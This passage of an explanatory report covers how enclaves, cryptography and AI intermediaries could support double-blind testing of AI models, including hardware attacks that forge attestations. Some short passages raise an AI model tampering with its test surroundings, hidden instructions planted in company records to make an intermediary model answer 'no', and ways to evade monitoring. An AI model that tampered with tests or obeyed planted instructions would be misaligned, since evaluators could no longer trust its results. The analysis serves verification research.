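Recent attacks show a malicious host may not need the chip manufacturer's help. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device that observes the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. It cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The team used it to extract signing keys from a fully updated Intel machine. With those keys, they could pass off an unprotected program as an enclave, and they also passed Nvidia's attestation.

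*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a different device, built from only $159 in parts, that interferes with the memory instead of just observing it. The team, which includes a Google employee, forged attestations on TDX, the Intel technology that protected the Gemini pilot. An attacker needs control of the server's software and a brief visit to install the device. The team suggests that a data-centre technician could do this, or that a government could compel access.

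Intel and AMD accept the findings but say their products are not meant to prevent physical attacks, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. A simple software update cannot fix the weakness. Enclaves were supposed to let users run workloads without trusting their cloud provider, but Chuang and colleagues conclude that users must make sure they do trust it, which in the Gemini pilot would mean trusting Google.

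Some attacks don't require physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes how a cloud host could use software to read an AMD enclave's memory and forge its attestation. AMD has since issued firmware updates. The 2024 rehearsal relied on the same AMD enclave technology.

Attackers can also target the connection to the enclave. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and his colleagues found that a client could verify a genuine enclave and then unknowingly send its data to a different machine. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this, as SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports. An evaluator could expose a private test set this way even if the real enclave worked correctly.

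According to *CloakLM* (2026), Nvidia's confidential mode controls which programs can read the GPU's memory but does not encrypt it, so the weights are readable there. Encrypting that memory would slow every calculation too much. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University (2026) point out that parts of this mode are also proprietary and undocumented, which makes it harder for outside researchers to check Nvidia's claims.

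Better physical protection might help. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks how the chip is used. If anyone opened the case, the device would erase its secret keys. The design would be open source so that rival countries could inspect it. Petrie and colleagues believe some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security.

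### What an audit of WhatsApp's enclaves found

An enclave can also fail because its designers made mistakes. Meta uses enclaves to run AI features such as summaries on WhatsApp messages without letting its staff read the messages. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* describes 28 problems the security company found before launch, eight of them high-severity.

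Several of the problems came from gaps in the attestation. The enclave loaded some settings after it had computed its hashes, so a malicious employee could have used those settings to add code that recorded messages, and users would still have received a valid attestation. The attestation reports also contained nothing to show that they were new, so an attacker who broke into one enclave could have reused its report to impersonate a genuine enclave indefinitely. The system also relied on old firmware to report its own version correctly.

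Meta fixed 16 of the problems completely and four partly before launch. It chose not to fix the remaining eight, which were minor. Trail of Bits attributes the problems to how Meta built the system, not to the idea of enclaves, but expects other projects to repeat them.

A developer and an evaluator that build their own enclave for a single test are unlikely to pay for an audit this thorough, which is a reason to use one well-audited system for many evaluations. But if every developer used PySyft, one undiscovered flaw could expose all of their models, and enclaves would concentrate risk in the same way a shared evaluator does.

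### Agents, safeguards and internal records

Both pilots used the simplest kind of test, in which a model answers a prompt and somebody grades the answer. Testing an AI agent also requires tools and other computers for the agent to use. An evaluator could put a simulated company network inside the enclave, if it fits. An enclave with no outside connections might also have prevented the break-ins during Irregular's exercises.

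Live monitoring, which Anthropic now requires in outside cyber tests with weakened safeguards, would be harder in a double-blind test. The developer can't watch because the agent's actions would reveal the test. The parties could agree on an automatic monitor that runs inside the enclave and can stop the test but can't send out a transcript. But if it stopped a run by mistake, nobody at the developer could see why.

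Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could detect a model that tampered with its surroundings, because the hash would no longer match and the test would stop. This would need additional work, because the attestation they describe measures software as it loads and would not automatically detect a change the model made later.

Secrecy also makes it harder to correct mistakes. If an enclave releases only a total score, nobody can check for grading errors like those OpenAI's staff found when testing Claude. AVERI avoided this problem by reading the answers, but Google could still learn which weaknesses to fix only if AVERI told it.

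Enclaves are even less suited to inspecting internal records. An enclave can prove that a program processed a particular file, but not that the file is complete or accurate. If a developer leaves a failed safety test out of its records, the enclave will process the file without detecting the omission, whereas embedded evaluators can at least ask employees what is missing.

### Showing that customers get the tested model

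A developer could pass a double-blind test with a cautious model and then sell a different one. Attestation can help because the enclave can record a hash of the weights it tested. Evaluators would then have the verifiable model number that Bucknall and colleagues wanted.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to customers. An enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record that links the model, the test and the score. Customers later use the model through another enclave, which checks that the weights match the record. Each answer includes a signature showing that it came from the model with that score.

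Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Amazon's enclaves did not support GPUs, so the model ran on ordinary processors and produced fewer than two tokens a second. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an unprotected GPU. The lack of a GPU caused most of the difference, while the enclave itself roughly doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues think a finished version on GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times.

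They also had to compress the model to fit it in the enclave. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the original. Their method can prove that a model is a compressed copy of the original, but the copy's safety score may not hold for the original.

The parties can rely less on any single manufacturer by repeating the test on several kinds of enclave. This makes a false result less likely but a leak of the questions more likely. Suppose each of three enclaves has an independent 5% chance of being broken. An attacker would have to break all three to falsify every result, and the chance that all three are broken is about 0.01%. Stealing the questions requires breaking only one, and the chance that at least one is broken is about 14%.

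### Cryptography without special hardware

Multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result together without a trusted machine. Suppose three developers plan to spend $40 billion, $25 billion and $35 billion on chips and want to know only the total. Each splits its figure into three random parts, keeps one and sends one to each of the others.

| | First part | Second part | Third part | Total |
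|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 75 | −50 | 15 | 40 |
| Developer B | 10 | 60 | −45 | 25 |
| Developer C | −20 | 5 | 50 | 35 |
| Column sum | 65 | 15 | 20 | 100 |

A adds up the first column, B the second and C the third. They publish only these column sums, which add up to $100 billion. Real systems choose the parts from a fixed range of numbers that wraps around like a clock, so that a single part reveals nothing about the original figure. Two developers who shared their information with each other could still work out the third's figure.

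Running an AI model this way is much harder. The work required grows with the number of elementary steps in the calculation, as Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues explain in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* (2025). A model that uses a trillion parameters for each token performs about two trillion additions and multiplications per token. In the method they describe, the parties would have to break each of these into many smaller encrypted steps.

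A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince others that a statement is true without revealing why. A developer could use one to prove that a model with a particular hash gave a particular answer, while keeping the weights secret. This would stop the developer from substituting another model, but it would not hide the test from the developer, which has to know the question to run the model and create the proof. Creating such a proof has also been far slower than running the model. Researchers at the AViD workshop reported that the gap had narrowed over the previous two years, and real-time proofs for frontier models look plausible in the coming years.

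A cheaper option is to rerun some of the questions on a separate machine and compare the answers. The second machine needs the weights, so they must be protected there too. The same model can also give slightly different answers to the same question, because GPUs may add numbers in a different order. A prototype described at the workshop overcomes this difficulty.

### An AI model as the intermediary

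Some questions are too vague for an ordinary program. Shumailov and colleagues propose giving them to an AI model that acts as the trusted third party. Both sides agree on the model, its instructions, what it may read and what it may answer. The model must keep no memory of the data afterwards and have no way to send information out except through the agreed answers.

One example is a regulator who wants to know whether a company stores customers' data unsafely. The model reads the company's code and database but can output only "yes" or "no". An evaluator could use the same method to search a developer's internal messages, which OpenAI's outside evaluators cannot read. The evaluator could ask whether anyone had reported that the safety monitor had failed, and get an answer without seeing private or commercial messages.

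Even one-word answers can reveal a lot if the evaluator asks enough questions. Suppose it wants to know how much computing power a developer used to train a model. It could repeatedly ask whether the figure is above or below the middle of the remaining range, and ten questions would narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original size. The parties would need to agree on a limit on the number of questions or approve each one.

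A bigger problem is that the model may be wrong. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check whether the points of a network were coloured correctly, meaning that no two connected points shared a colour. It was right only 35% of the time. Of the colourings it approved, 83% were correct, but it approved only 14% of the correct ones.

These results are little evidence about current models, which are much more capable. The instructions were also confusing, because they numbered the colours from 1 to 3 but gave an example that used 0, 1 and 2. A model that took the instructions literally could have rejected correct answers. Gemini succeeded more often when it wrote a program to check the colouring, so a sensible system would use ordinary code for any question precise enough to be answered that way.

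A dishonest company could also try to fool the model, for instance by hiding instructions in its records that tell the model to answer "no". An open model makes this easier because the company can practise on its own copy. But a secret model is harder to verify, and the other side may not trust it. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that their approach offers weaker guarantees than cryptography.

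They also suggest using a public model to inspect secret code inside an enclave. This could have partly solved a problem in the Gemini pilot, where AVERI could not read all of Google's code. A model could have searched the unread code for ways to send out the prompts and reported only whether it found any. Finding none would not have proved the code safe, but it would have given AVERI some evidence beyond Google's assurances.

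### Trust questions for double-blind tests

| | Trask and colleagues' design | The Gemini pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see the model? | Only the developer sees the weights; the evaluator sees the agreed output | AVERI saw the model's answers but not its weights |
| Who can see the test? | Only the evaluator, unless someone breaks the enclave | Only the evaluators, unless Google tampered with its cloud or used the uninspected code to copy the prompts |
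| Who can falsify the result? | The developer, by supplying a different model; anyone who can forge an attestation | Google, in either way; AVERI, by misgrading the answers |
| Who can cut off access? | Whoever starts the enclave, or the cloud provider; either party can refuse to approve the code | Google, as the cloud provider; any party could withhold approval |
| Who decides what is published? | The parties agree in advance who receives the result, but need a contract to settle publication | Google and its partners published a joint report without scores |
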